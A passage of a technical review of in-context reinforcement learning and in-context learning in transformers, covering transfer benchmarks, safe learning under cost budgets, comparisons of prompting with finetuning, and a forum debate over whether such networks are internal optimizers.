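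Their method, SPARC, trains two policies together. One receives the car's properties, while the other learns to infer a summary of them from recent observations and actions. Only the second policy drives in the test. Grooten and colleagues compared it with a policy that had no history and with one that received the true properties even in the test. The results for unfamiliar cars were as follows, where the time ratio divides the agent's lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and counts a failed lap as 2:

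| Track | Policy | Time ratio | Cars that completed a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | No history | 1.064 | 95.2% |
| Grand Valley | SPARC | 1.049 | 98.1% |
| Grand Valley | True properties | 1.135 | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring | No history | 1.175 | 81.9% |
| Nürburgring | SPARC | 1.120 | 89.0% |
| Nürburgring | True properties | 1.118 | 89.6% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | No history | 0.956 | 100% |
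| Catalunya Rallycross | SPARC | 0.963 | 100% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | True properties | 1.135 | 85.3% |

The policy without history came close to SPARC on Grand Valley and was slightly faster on Catalunya. SPARC leads on Grand Valley and the Nürburgring because it completed more laps. Excluding failures, the ratios are about 1.02 without history and 1.03 for SPARC on Grand Valley, and 0.99 and 1.01 on the Nürburgring. This comparison isn't fair because the two policies failed with different cars, but adaptation seems to have helped mainly with cars that were hard to keep under control.

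Even the policy given the car's true properties failed with about 15% of the cars on Catalunya, presumably because it had never learned what such extreme values imply. SPARC's history contains no rewards and covers only recent driving. SPARC uses it to identify the car, which is a narrower skill than learning by trial and error over several episodes.

In their survey, Moeini and colleagues describe a test with a larger change in the agent's body. Louis Kirsch and colleagues trained an agent on tasks for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and it then solved Cartpole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. They created extra training tasks by randomly projecting the observations and actions, so the meaning of each input varied between tasks. Interpolation between Ant tasks can hardly explain this transfer, although Cartpole is one of the simplest control problems.

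### Telling adaptation from a robust fixed policy

As the racing results illustrate, an agent can succeed at many unseen tasks without learning anything during the test. For example, an agent could start at the centre of a 9×9 Dark Room and always walk outwards in the same spiral. It would reach every possible goal, after 40 moves on average, without using its context. An agent that remembers where it found the goal needs 4.4 moves on average in later episodes.

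Plotting the return over episodes distinguishes these two agents, because the spiral's return stays flat. But a rising curve isn't proof of learning. The transformer that Dai and colleagues trained on sorted records learned how skilful to be at each stage, and an agent could follow such a schedule whatever rewards it received. Changing the context would expose it:

| Agent | Return over episodes | Rewards removed from the context | History from another task |
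|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks the same spiral | Flat | No change | No change |
| Walks the spiral with fewer errors each time | Rises | No change | No change |
| Returns to the goal it remembers | Rises | Stops improving | Goes to the wrong square |

Removing the rewards or shuffling the context also produces an input unlike any in training, so a fall in return could come from the unfamiliar input as well as from the missing information. A complete history from another task is a cleaner control because it resembles the network's training inputs, and it lets the experimenter predict specifically where the agent will go. Zisman and colleagues applied a similar control inside the network. When they shuffled the matches in their lookup layer, the layer's benefit disappeared.

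Sometimes the benchmark itself leaves little to learn from the context. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measure how much a hidden property $\theta$ of the environment would still help to predict the next state $s'$ once the current state $s$ and action $a$ are known. They call this the predictive headroom:

$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a).$$

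Suppose one of two equally likely winds is blowing, and each leads to a different next state. If the agent's position gives no clue about the wind, knowing the wind provides $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats of information about the next state, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the wind has pushed the agent far enough to one side that its position identifies the wind with 95% certainty, knowing the wind adds only about 0.20 nats.

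Smirnov and colleagues found this effect in a small grid world with hidden wind. Averaged evenly over all interior positions and all winds, the wind made a difference of 0.871 nats. At the positions the agent actually visited, and allowing for what each position revealed about the wind, the headroom was only 0.077 nats. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every two steps raised it to 0.723. A second grid world, in which actions failed at a hidden rate, also had little headroom (0.055), but here the failure rate had little effect on the next state anywhere. Its evenly weighted average was just 0.062.

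In environments like these, a policy without memory might do almost as well as an adaptive one, so a small gap between them wouldn't mean that the adaptive method had failed. But the measurements come from random actions, and a trained policy would visit different states. The measure also ignores rewards. In Dark Room, moves work the same way in every task, so the headroom is zero even though the agent has to find a goal. A version for such tasks would have to measure how much the context helps predict rewards.

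### New sets of actions

A standard policy network has one output per action, so it can't select an action added after training. Headless-AD, a variant of algorithm distillation by Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues, removes this restriction. According to a survey by Moeini and colleagues, the method gives every action a random vector and trains the network to output a vector. The agent then takes the action whose vector is most similar to the output, so adding an action only requires giving it a vector. If three actions have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, an output of $(0.2,0.9)$ selects the second.

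Because the vectors are random, the network has to infer from the context what each one does. The random projections in the Ant experiment work in much the same way. But the rest of the task can stay familiar, so success with new actions isn't evidence of transfer to new environments.

### New games from demonstrations

Raparthy and colleagues tested transfer to new environments in MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks, and Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. For each collection, they trained a transformer on 12 tasks and tested it on four others. One Procgen training game has a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, while one test game has a ninja that jumps across ledges and avoids bombs.

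Each training sequence contained several episodes of expert agents playing the same level. The episodes differed because the environment sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. In the test, the transformer received up to seven expert demonstrations of the new game and then played it. Its return generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and in most of the games it beat a baseline that looked up the expert's action for each state.

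Training on several episodes at a time was essential. In a simpler experiment, Raparthy and colleagues trained transformers on one MiniHack task and tested them on another with a single demonstration. The transformer trained on multi-episode sequences had an average return of 0.78, compared with −0.32 for the one trained on single episodes.

The games are about as new to the network as any test tasks in this field, but it learns them by imitation. Its sequences contain observations and actions but no rewards, so they don't directly show whether an episode went well. The result is strong evidence that in-context imitation can transfer to new games, but it doesn't show that exploration can.

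Raparthy and colleagues also checked whether the transformer used the demonstration. They measured how often it chose the demonstrated action in a state that the demonstration had included, and compared this with its return on eight new MiniHack tasks:

| New tasks | Agreement with the demonstration | Return | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Memento-F2 | High | High | The network learned from the context |
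| MazeWalk-15, MazeWalk-45 | Low | High | It used skills already in its weights |
| River-Narrow, Memento-F4 | High | Low | A few mistakes led to states with no way back |
| Lava-Crossing, Hide-N-Seek-Big | Low | Low | The tasks were too unlike those in training |

The two MazeWalk tasks are larger versions of a training task. Without the check, the network's success on them would have looked like in-context learning. The unforgiving tasks show why learning to act is harder than learning a regression function. An agent that is right 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

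New games are much harder when the agent gets no demonstrations. Moeini and colleagues' survey describes only initial progress, by AMAGO-2 and a retrieval-based agent, in an easier setting. There, the games are the same as in training, and only details such as textures or starting positions change. AMAGO-2 has a similar result in Meta-World, a robot manipulation benchmark. Its ML45 version has 45 task categories for training and five new ones for testing, and AMAGO-2 generalized within the 45 training categories. On the scale above, both results are at the level of new goals and layouts.

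### One network for many domains

Some recent projects train one network on very different environments. *Vintix* (2025) reports normalized scores of at least 0.86 on ten of eleven simulated control tasks. On a humanoid robot it scored 0.97, while two other agents, JAT and REGENT, scored 0.10 and 0.02. But it scored about zero on two robot manipulation tasks, picking an object from a bin and closing a box, where REGENT scored 0.67 and 0.93. High scores across many machines show that one network can control them all, but not that it can learn to control a new one. The successor paper, *Vintix II* (2026), reports that cross-domain algorithm distillation worked well on training tasks but remained limited on unseen ones.

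*Vintix II* switches to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action. The training tasks include robot movement and manipulation, heating and ventilation control, and driving. Continuous actions make this prediction harder. If half of the tasks that still seem possible call for a hard left turn and half for a hard right turn, a network that outputs the average drives straight ahead, which is wrong for all of them. *Vintix II* therefore uses a flow-based output, which turns random noise into samples from a complicated distribution and can choose left or right. It reports much better results on unseen tasks than earlier models of this kind, but the training method and the output changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

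According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL trains on a vast set of generated tasks with random rewards and transitions, then adapts to new tasks through its context alone. All these tasks have discrete states and actions, so they don't cover continuous robot control. *ICR-RL* uses no reinforcement learning data for training, so its performance can't come from having trained in similar rooms or on similar robots. It turns reinforcement learning into a regression problem and solves it with a general regression model such as TabPFN, which learns from examples in its context. But people designed the reduction to regression, so training produced a learning algorithm only for regression.

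### What governs transfer

Comparisons between agents are weak evidence of what makes them transfer, because the agents usually differ in architecture, data and training at once. Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence. In their survey, Moeini and colleagues list larger models, longer training and more varied experience as factors that improve generalization, but they also call the stronger generalization of recent agents an open problem.

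More training tasks helped in Laskin and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiment, where models trained on 18 or fewer tasks learned no new ones. Raparthy and colleagues trained on one, eight or 12 MiniHack tasks and found that the benefit levelled off. With fewer tasks, the network could learn only some new tasks from a demonstration. They also varied the number of levels from 2,000 to 100,000. Performance on a different task improved up to about 30,000 levels, and they suspect that further levels added little variety. Having a demonstration helped only as the data grew. Larger models did better up to 30 million weights but not beyond.

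Another experiment tested a different kind of variety by training the transformer either in an environment that always carried out its chosen actions or in one that sometimes repeated the previous action instead. Training with random repetition raised the return on a new task from 0.82 to 0.96 when the test environment was predictable and from 0.71 to 0.85 when it repeated actions at random. In a predictable environment, two episodes of the same level can be identical, so the network can succeed in training by copying actions from the earlier one. These returns are averages over three random seeds with large spreads, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

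The quality of the source data can matter more than its quantity. Kirsch and colleagues found that the faster the agents in the training records improved, the faster the trained agent learned a new task. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, algorithm distillation from real learning histories coped with the centre-to-edge shift in the obstacle version of Dark Room, though less well than SCARED. A version that used noise distillation failed to adapt because its data lacked variety. Orderly improvement in the records may not be enough when the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

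SCARED, which trains by reinforcement learning, did better with longer contexts and its performance hardly depended on model size, while algorithm distillation did better with shorter contexts and depended heavily on model size. The paper suggests that training on a fixed set of records makes it harder to learn how early actions affect much later rewards.

### When the task changes during deployment

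All these tests keep the task fixed while the agent learns it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what can happen when the task changes. Part of the context may then describe conditions that no longer hold, so a longer context doesn't always give the agent more evidence. The survey classifies changes by what changes (such as the rewards, the dynamics or the meaning of an action), how the change unfolds, and how visible it is to the agent.

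Suppose that arm A of a bandit gives a reward on 80% of trials for the first 100 trials and on 20% after that, while arm B always gives one on 50%. An agent that averages over all its experience with A needs 100 more trials of A before A looks no better than B. An agent that uses only the last 20 trials of A needs ten, but its estimate is less precise while the reward rate is stable, with a typical error of about 0.09 instead of 0.04. If A later returns to 80%, this agent also has to learn that rate again. A transformer whose context is full drops the oldest material, whether or not that material is still useful.

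Average return can hide slow recovery. If the bandit runs for 1,000 trials, the best possible policy earns 530 rewards on average. The agent that takes 100 trials to abandon A chooses the wrong arm 100 times in a row but loses only about 30 of those rewards, less than 6%. Run and Ding therefore argue that neither average return nor success on held-out tasks shows whether an agent can handle change. They recommend measuring how quickly it recovers, how much outdated context harms it, and its dynamic regret, which compares its reward with that of the best policy at each moment. They note that the field has no shared standard for reporting these results.

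### Safety while the agent learns

An agent that learns during deployment also makes its mistakes during deployment. Moeini and colleagues study this with tasks that have costs as well as rewards. SCARED has to maximize the total return over $K$ episodes while keeping the expected cost of every episode within a budget $\delta$ that the user chooses:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[G_c(\tau_k)]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k,$$

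where $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ its cost. During training, a penalty applies only to the excess over the budget. With a budget of 5 and expected costs of 8 and 3 in two episodes, the penalty is proportional to 3, and the agent gains nothing by making the second episode safer still. The policy also receives the budget as an input.

One test places 25 invisible obstacles in a 9×9 Dark Room, and each step onto one lowers the reward by 1. The agent can locate an obstacle only by stepping on it. If the obstacles were spread evenly, a four-step walk onto unexplored squares would avoid all of them 22% of the time. The obstacles cluster near the centre in training and near the edge in testing, so a network that had only learned to expect them in the middle would be at a disadvantage in testing.

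Two other tests move the shifted goals and obstacles into continuous simulations of a wheeled car and a simpler robot. The last two, with the robots Ant and HalfCheetah, only vary the target speed within the training range, which the paper treats as easier. In all five tests, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes, and its return was higher when the budget was larger. Algorithm distillation did reasonably well in the obstacle room, but with the Ant robot its cost rose and its return fell as the context grew.

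SCARED's policy can still choose an action that is likely to exceed the budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check before each action. Another part of the network, which learns alongside the policy during training, predicts the remaining cost $\hat Q(a)$ of the episode after action $a$. When the actions form a fixed list, the shield multiplies the policy's probability of each action by

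$$e^{-\max(0,\ \hat Q(a)-B)},$$

where $B$ is the unspent budget, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two actions are equally likely, $B=2$ and their predicted costs are 1 and 4, the shield changes their probabilities to 88% and 12%. The weights stay fixed, but the predictions change as the context grows. Averages over 100 test tasks, with and without the shield, include the following:

| Test | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
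|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room with obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant, new target speeds | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah, new target speeds | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

HalfCheetah became safer, but its return fell by 39%. Kwon and colleagues think the cause may be the network's predictions, which were least accurate for this robot. The shielded agent mostly stayed within its budget but went over when the budget was close to zero.

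In the two continuous navigation tests, the shield raised the cost in the first episodes and lowered it only later. Kwon and colleagues limit the average cost over all episodes, whereas SCARED's objective limits the cost of each episode. Costs of 5, 1, 0 and 0 average 1.5, which meets a budget of 2 even though the first episode's cost is more than twice the budget. The limit on each episode is more relevant for a physical robot that could break in its first episode.

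## Evidence from pretrained language models

Regression transformers and distilled agents train on data that requires learning from context, but language models train on ordinary text. It's therefore unclear what an inner learner in a language model would fit, or which loss it would reduce. For this reason, researchers have mostly compared putting a few examples in a model's prompt with finetuning the model, which means continuing its training with gradient steps on the same examples. If the model responds similarly in both cases, the two processes may be related.

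### The claim that prompting is implicit finetuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that they are. Their derivation starts with one attention head and drops the softmax and the scaling factor. If the columns of $X$ are the tokens of the question and those of $X'$ are the tokens of the demonstrations, the head's output for a query $q$ is

$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q+W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q=(W_0+\Delta W)\,q .$$

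Here $W_0$ is the matrix that the head would apply without demonstrations, and $\Delta W$ is what the demonstrations add. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of outer products, each of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the demonstrations' values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit finetuning.

This is the fast-weight identity of Schlag and colleagues again, and it holds for any weights. A sum of outer products is a gradient step only if one vector in each product is an error. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value matrix computes that error by subtracting the target from a prediction. The general formula doesn't require a language model's values to be errors. For example, if keys and values both equalled the inputs, $\Delta W$ would contain no information about the targets.

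The case for the claim therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models on six text classification tasks with up to 32 demonstrations. They finetuned the same models on the same demonstrations, changing only the key and value matrices and using each example once, in the order of the prompt. In the table below, the two similarities are cosines, and the last measure is a Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely:

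| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that prompting also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

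The high percentages in the top row are weaker evidence than they seem. On SST2, a sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. Prompting with demonstrations left only 7.3% of answers wrong, so it must have corrected at least three-quarters of the 29.5% that the model originally got wrong. It would be surprising if it missed many of the few that finetuning corrected. The measure also ignores examples that prompting corrected and finetuning didn't, which accounted for most of the improvement on SST2.

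A cosine of 0.186, or an angle of about 79 degrees, is well above chance for long vectors. But random changes are a poor baseline because they don't improve a model's answers. Any two changes that make "positive" more likely after a good review may share a direction, whatever produced them.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use the analogy to improve attention. They added a decaying average of past values to attention, modeled on momentum, the decaying average of past gradients that optimizers often use. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note is known to help language models, so the improvement may be unrelated to gradient descent.

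### Untrained networks as a control

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before calculating its change, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $(1,0,0)$, prompting adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and finetuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two additions are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. After scaling, the outputs are $(0.5,0.87,0)$ and $(0.5,0,0.87)$. Both changes now include a drop from 1 to 0.5 in the first coordinate, which raises their similarity to 0.25. Without the scaling, the average similarity in the language model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

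They then ran the same test on networks with random weights. Such networks can't learn from demonstrations, so any similarity between prompting and finetuning them can't come from a learned optimizer. Averaged over five tasks, the similarity score for attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained networks. A network with trained embeddings and normalization but otherwise random weights scored 0.12. Perhaps the scores are above zero because prompting and finetuning process the same words, which would push the outputs of almost any network in related directions.

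The comparison with an untrained network weakens the evidence less for attention weights. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in these weights instead of the weights themselves, similarity averaged 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one. Most of that difference came from two of the five tasks. Training may therefore explain some of the similarity, but not much.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that each layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, while in finetuning the change to a layer also depends on gradients from all the later layers. They tried a version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and changes only its own weights. The average similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes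 in attention weights. The scores remained low, however, and some of the increase may be due to the method's much larger updates.

These results are evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like finetuning of the whole model, but not against the mechanism found in regression transformers, where "gradient descent" means something different. A regression transformer adjusts the coefficients of a small linear model, whose gradient is simple enough for one attention layer to compute. Dai and colleagues compare prompting with gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, which a forward pass could match only by imitating backpropagation through billions of weights. A language model that fails to do this could still fit a small model to the examples in its prompt.

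### Example order and output probabilities

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to both versions. They first point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs key and query matrices that would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices contain far fewer values near zero.

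But zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If every vector in a network turns by 45 degrees and the matrices turn with them, the network computes the same function, yet

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training doesn't force a language model to keep inputs and targets in separate coordinates, so counting zeros in its weights isn't a good test for the construction. Many sets of weights can implement the same algorithm, which also weakens another of their observations, that the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept changing late in training while its in-context learning stayed about the same.

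Shen and colleagues' stronger argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the examples' gradients, so their order doesn't affect the result. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. If the model were running this kind of gradient descent on its demonstrations, the probabilities would not have changed with the order.

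Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take examples one at a time, in which case their order matters. Suppose a model with one coefficient starts from zero and learns from the conflicting examples $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$ with a learning rate of 0.5. In this order, the coefficient goes to 1 and then back to 0.5. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 1. Shen and colleagues tested optimizers that process examples in small batches, including Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and LLaMA-7B was still more sensitive to order when prompted than when finetuned. They found the same with GPT-J and Qwen-7B. However, a prompt presents each example once, whereas finetuning went through the examples up to 200 times and became less sensitive to order as it continued.

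A transformer with a causal mask could also run gradient descent and still be sensitive to the order of its examples. When each layer takes one gradient step, the mask lets each example's target change only in response to earlier examples. Reordering the prompt changes the targets that later layers receive, which changes the final prediction. The result therefore rules out algorithms that ignore order, but not gradient descent in a masked network.

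Shen and colleagues also compared the ten words to which the model gave the highest probability after prompting and after finetuning. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. With few examples, finetuning was much less accurate than prompting. On the news task, finetuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, while prompting reached about 69% with only a few. Finetuning one layer's value matrix, where the construction stores its starting coefficients, left a similar gap.

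This is strong evidence that prompting and finetuning differ in practice. It is weaker evidence about an inner learner, because finetuning a value matrix to predict the next word isn't the same as fitting a small model inside the activations with some other loss. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network where such a learner might be, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

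### Recognizing a task that the model already knows

A prompt may also improve a model's answers without teaching it anything about the task. For example, a prompt might pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then give Germany. Regression on those two pairs could not produce "Berlin", so the model must have learned that fact in training. The examples only indicate which fact about Germany to give. This resembles the lookup in regression networks with few training tasks, where the prompt identifies a known coefficient vector. Shen and colleagues suggest that such recognition helps explain why a few demonstrations work so much better than finetuning on them.

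Paris and Tokyo are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so these two examples leave the task ambiguous. Adding Australia and Canberra shows that the task is to name the capital, because Australia's largest city is Sydney. The model can then choose between two relations it learned in pretraining, without fitting any coefficients.

But gradient descent could make the same choice. Suppose an inner model gives the capital and the largest city a weight of 0.5 each, then adds the weighted answers. For France both answers are Paris, so the prediction is right and the weights don't change. For Australia the prediction is half Canberra and half Sydney. One gradient step on the squared error with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to 1 and 0, so the inner model now always gives capitals. A language model could therefore answer a prompt about capital cities correctly either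 by lookup or by fitting weights to known relations, and we can't infer which it uses from correct answers alone.

Testing a model on invented facts rules out recognition, but the model may still copy the answers from its prompt. In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, correctly answered every question about made-up dictionaries of up to 32 entries when the dictionary was in its prompt. It can't have known the entries from training, but it could have found the matching entry and copied the answer, as an induction head does. Showing that a language model fits something requires a question whose answer is in neither its weights nor its prompt, such as the value of an unfamiliar function at a new input. The earlier finding that GPT-3 did about as well as Bayesian regression on numerical prompts meets this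 requirement. It shows that recognition can't explain everything language models do in context, though it doesn't identify their method.

### Rewriting a prompt as a change in weights

A newer line of work proves an exact relation between prompts and weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a token without the prompt, and $a_C$ its output with the prompt. The MLP receives $a_C$ and computes $Wa_C$. If it received $a$ instead, it would reach the same result with the weights $W+\Delta W$, where

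$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ confirms this, because the factor $a^\top a$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a_C-a)$, exactly the difference that the prompt makes. $\Delta W$ has rank one, and Dherin and colleagues prove that no smaller change has the same effect on the layer's output. If a residual connection also carries $a$ past the MLP, the output bias needs a matching change.

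For example, let $W=(1,\,2)$, $a=(1,0)^\top$ and $a_C=(1,1)^\top$. The layer outputs 3 with the prompt and 1 without it. The formula gives $\Delta W=(2,\,0)$, and the new weights $(3,\,2)$ applied to $a$ give 3. Suppose the next token has $a=(0,1)^\top$ and the prompt moves it by the same amount, to $(0,2)^\top$. The correct output is then 4, but the new weights give 2, so this token needs a different $\Delta W$.

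Dherin and colleagues confirmed the identity in a ten-layer regression transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Language models such as Gemma have no output biases and use a different kind of MLP, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues derived a version for them in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). This version makes a rank-one change to two matrices in each MLP and rescales the output. They tested it on Gemma 3 models with a prompt asking for a one-sentence Martian weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. With the changed weights and no prompt, the models produced almost exactly the same probabilities as they did with the original weights and the prompt.

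### Why the identity doesn't establish optimization

This resembles learning because the prompt's effect can be written as a change in weights. Calculating that change requires first running the attention layer on the prompt, because the formula contains $a_C$. Goldwaser and colleagues' algorithm does this explicitly. For every new token, it runs the whole model with the prompt, records each layer's output, and solves for weights that reproduce those outputs. The original model never performs this calculation, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit.

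Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same outputs, and that in theory changing only the last layer could reproduce the prompt's entire effect. They prefer small changes spread over all the layers, partly because these are easier to interpret. Since all these changes produce the same outputs, none of them can show where or how the model learns.

Dherin and colleagues also write these changes as gradient descent. As a prompt grows one token at a time, the equivalent weights move through a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2$ and so on. Each move is a gradient step on a different loss. They acknowledge that any sequence can be written this way, which would include random changes. For example, if a weight moves from 1 to 4 and then to 2, the moves are gradient steps with learning rate 1 on the losses $-3w$ and then $2w$. Each loss is derived from the move itself,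 so it can't explain why the weight moved.

The identity also holds for prompts without examples, such as the request for a Martian forecast, even though an optimizer should reduce some error and these prompts may provide none to reduce. It also holds for networks with random weights and when a recurrent network replaces attention. Because every network has this property, it can't be used to tell which ones learned to optimize. The similarity scores of untrained networks raised the same problem.

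Dherin and colleagues showed that, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit update becomes a gradient step on the least-squares loss, which is essentially von Oswald and colleagues' construction. They also finetuned a regression transformer's MLP on the examples in its prompt and compared the result with the implicit updates. Both lowered the test error in much the same way, and the updates pointed in similar directions. This comparison is better evidence than the construction because it could have turned out otherwise. But the network was trained on regression prompts, so the result adds to the evidence for in-context gradient descent in such networks and provides little evidence about models trained on text.

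### Making one change serve for every token

A change that works for only one token is no use for storing a prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for a single change that approximates all the separate ones. They run Gemma 3 1B on sample inputs with and without an instruction. At each layer they average the differences in attention output to get a vector, and use ridge regression to find a matrix that best reproduces the individual changes. The model then runs without the instruction:

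| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Capital of a country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting. That is fair for translation, but with the changed weights the model got about two-fifths fewer capitals right than with prompting. For the dictionaries, accuracy also fell considerably when the questions were worded differently from the wording used to calculate the change.

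The successes show that a fixed change in weights can replace some instructions. This fits the idea that an instruction selects a skill the model already has, since Gemma could add and translate before its weights were changed. The optimization in this procedure is the ridge regression that the researchers run on recorded activations, so the procedure's success doesn't imply that Gemma runs anything similar when it reads a prompt.

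### Learning from rewards in a prompt

These comparisons don't involve trial and error, but a prompt can contain a record of actions and rewards, and a language model might choose better actions as the record grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) claims that language models use temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can look for a feature that tracks the TD error, the difference between a state's old value estimate and the new one.

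Such a feature could easily be confused with one that follows reward. In the earlier example, state A leads to state B without a reward, and B leads to a reward of 1. Suppose that a model has learned B's value but still values A at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the TD error is 0.9 on the move to B and 0 when the reward arrives. A feature for reward would be inactive on the move to B and active when the reward arrives. A feature for surprise might also be active on the move to B, but it would respond just as much to an unexpected move to a state with a value of 0.

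Even a feature that passes these checks might have no influence on the model's choices. Suppressing it during the move to B is a causal test. If the model learns by TD updates, the suppression should keep its estimate for A near 0 but leave its existing estimate for B intact. If both estimates collapse, the intervention has probably damaged the model's ability to read the record.

Simple strategies can also look like successful learning in tests of exploration, and a language model may know them from descriptions of bandits in its training text. For example, a model could try each arm once and then stay with whichever gave a reward, choosing at random if both or neither did. With arms that give a reward 90% and 10% of the time, this strategy settles on the better arm in 90% of runs, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.82. With arms that give a reward 60% and 50% of the time, it settles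 on the better arm in only 55% of runs, however long the game lasts. A bandit test therefore needs arms with similar reward rates and enough trials for a model that keeps exploring to do better than this strategy.

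## Arguments over whether these networks contain an internal optimizer

Soon after von Oswald and colleagues reported that small transformers learn regression by gradient descent, readers on an AI safety forum began to argue about what to call the result. Lawrence Chan had summarized the work in a post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. One reader, davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, replied that calling such a network an optimizer "strikes me as vacuous" unless it can adapt to a change of objective function.

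nostalgebraist's worry is that any program maximizes something. A program that always prints 7 maximizes $-(x-7)^2$, and we can invent a similar function for any other program after seeing what it does. Ordinary training software is different, because it accepts whatever loss the programmer writes and works out the gradient. The transformer has one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error.

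Chan leaned towards davidad's view. He put the result in the same category as RL² and algorithm distillation, though he found the evidence about mechanism more interesting than the label. In the comments he agreed that an optimizer could reasonably mean a process that someone can redirect, but he wasn't sure where to draw the line, such as whether a circuit would count if a prompt could switch it between three losses, or if switching required changing one internal parameter.

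### Changing the objective

The single regression layer meets davidad's criterion, since it lowers a loss by the same kind of step that trained it. But we can't identify that loss from one step starting at zero. On the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a step on squared error at learning rate 0.2 takes the coefficient $w$ to 1. So does a step on $-\frac1N\sum_i y_iwx_i$, which decreases without bound as $w$ grows. The results differ only from the second step, which gives 1.5 for squared error and 2 for the other loss. Deeper networks are therefore much better examples of optimization than the single layer, although the single layer has the cleanest proofs.

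The layer fails nostalgebraist's test if the new objective is absolute error. Suppose the second target is 40 instead of 4. The squared-error step grows from 1 to 8.2, while a step on absolute error stays at 0.3, because it depends only on the sign of each error. No choice of matrices lets a linear layer compute that sign. Bai and colleagues' constructions handle many other losses, but each loss needs its own weights, so each construction is still a fixed formula.

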